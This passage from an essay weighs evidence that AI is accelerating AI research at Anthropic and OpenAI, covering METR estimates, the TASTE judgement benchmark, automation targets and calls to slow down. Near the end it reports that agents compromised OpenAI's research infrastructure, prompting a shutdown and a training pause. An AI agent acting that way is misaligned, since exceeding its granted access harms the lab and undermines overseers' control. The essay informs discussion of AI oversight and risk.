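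In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR was confident the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the 1.9 estimate, AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, and on the 1.4 estimate to about 1.3 times. Under the bottleneck formula, AI would produce a speed-up of 1.7 if it did a little under half the work ten times as fast.

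But METR had no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), and thought other factors had probably contributed to it in late 2025. Mollick's new era begins then, so the improvement that made agents useful was probably not mainly the result of AI building AI.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable commercial motive. But the best public evidence on RSI is therefore largely the judgement of a few people who saw documents the public can't read. METR also writes that much of the evidence it found most informative had several plausible interpretations.

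Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August it reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Separately, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

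These findings make it likely that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic, probably by less than a factor of two. They don't show that the speed-up is growing, which a self-accelerating loop requires, because a single jump to a faster pace would produce the same 1.9. METR's graph doesn't settle this either. The doubling time of about 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is no shorter than METR's fastest estimate in January, and the tasks had changed.

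In June, Mollick (2026) proposed a simpler sign. If AI were improving itself even in a limited way, companies should release models and products more often. He thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at other labs. The pace of releases is worth watching, but companies can also increase it by hiring people, buying chips or making each update smaller.

Mollick writes that the curves would get steeper "if the loop does close". At Anthropic, benchmark progress seems to have sped up while people were still in the loop, so he was probably too cautious about when acceleration would begin. But a speed-up of less than twofold is far from the explosive growth some models predict.

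### Choosing what to work on

No AI company has shown the loop running without people. OpenAI writes that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. Its records support this. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work, from deciding what to do through building and running experiments to communicating the results. Use of agents grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. Agents also often needed direction during a task. A person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

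Baig, Joren and Benton tested research judgement directly in *TASTE* (August 2026). They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. In Sarah Wang's rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

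With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually score between about 40% and 60%. So the best result in August is barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below chance may be bad luck. But the newer models are much better at programming than the old ones, and the rerun shows no sign of a similar gain in judgement. This fits Hassabis's view that finding the right question is harder than answering it, and the earlier result that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful.

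Poor judgement may matter less than it seems if experiments take little time and computing power. The agents in Chen Yueh-Han's study didn't need to know which method would work, because they could test many and keep the best. A lab could do the same with some of its research. But testing bad ideas also uses chips, so making up for poor judgement this way would worsen the shortage of computing power. It works best with small models, which are quick to test, and worst with the largest training runs, where a mistaken choice could waste months.

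### Deadlines and brakes

OpenAI has the most definite plan. In October 2025, according to eWeek, its chief executive, Sam Altman, set a target of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September, OpenAI said it had met the first target. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system that finished one such task in five might qualify. The announcement is therefore less informative than the success rates published in November.

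OpenAI describes the 2028 system as an automated researcher that can work "under human supervision", so people would still oversee AI's work on building better AI even if OpenAI meets its deadline.

Amodei's prediction of six to twelve months for software engineering runs out in January 2027. OpenAI's 25% success rate on serving code suggests that he was too optimistic, unless Anthropic's internal agents are much better. Neither Amodei nor Hassabis gave a firm date for the loop, but Hassabis put a 50% chance on AI having all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He said that if self-improvement isn't enough by itself, the field will need other advances, such as AI that keeps learning after training.

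The people in charge of these plans have also begun to argue for slowing down. At Davos, Hassabis said a somewhat slower pace would be better for the world. Amodei agreed, but said companies couldn't slow down because geopolitical rivals were building the same technology. Brinsa reports that by September Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called that month for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full RSI safely.

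OpenAI has already had to slow its AI development once. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. Then, for two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August it tightened restrictions on its new Astra model because of early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

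In the following week, computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Restricting one dangerous model therefore barely reduced total training, and slowing AI research as a whole would probably require limits on computing power as well as on particular models.
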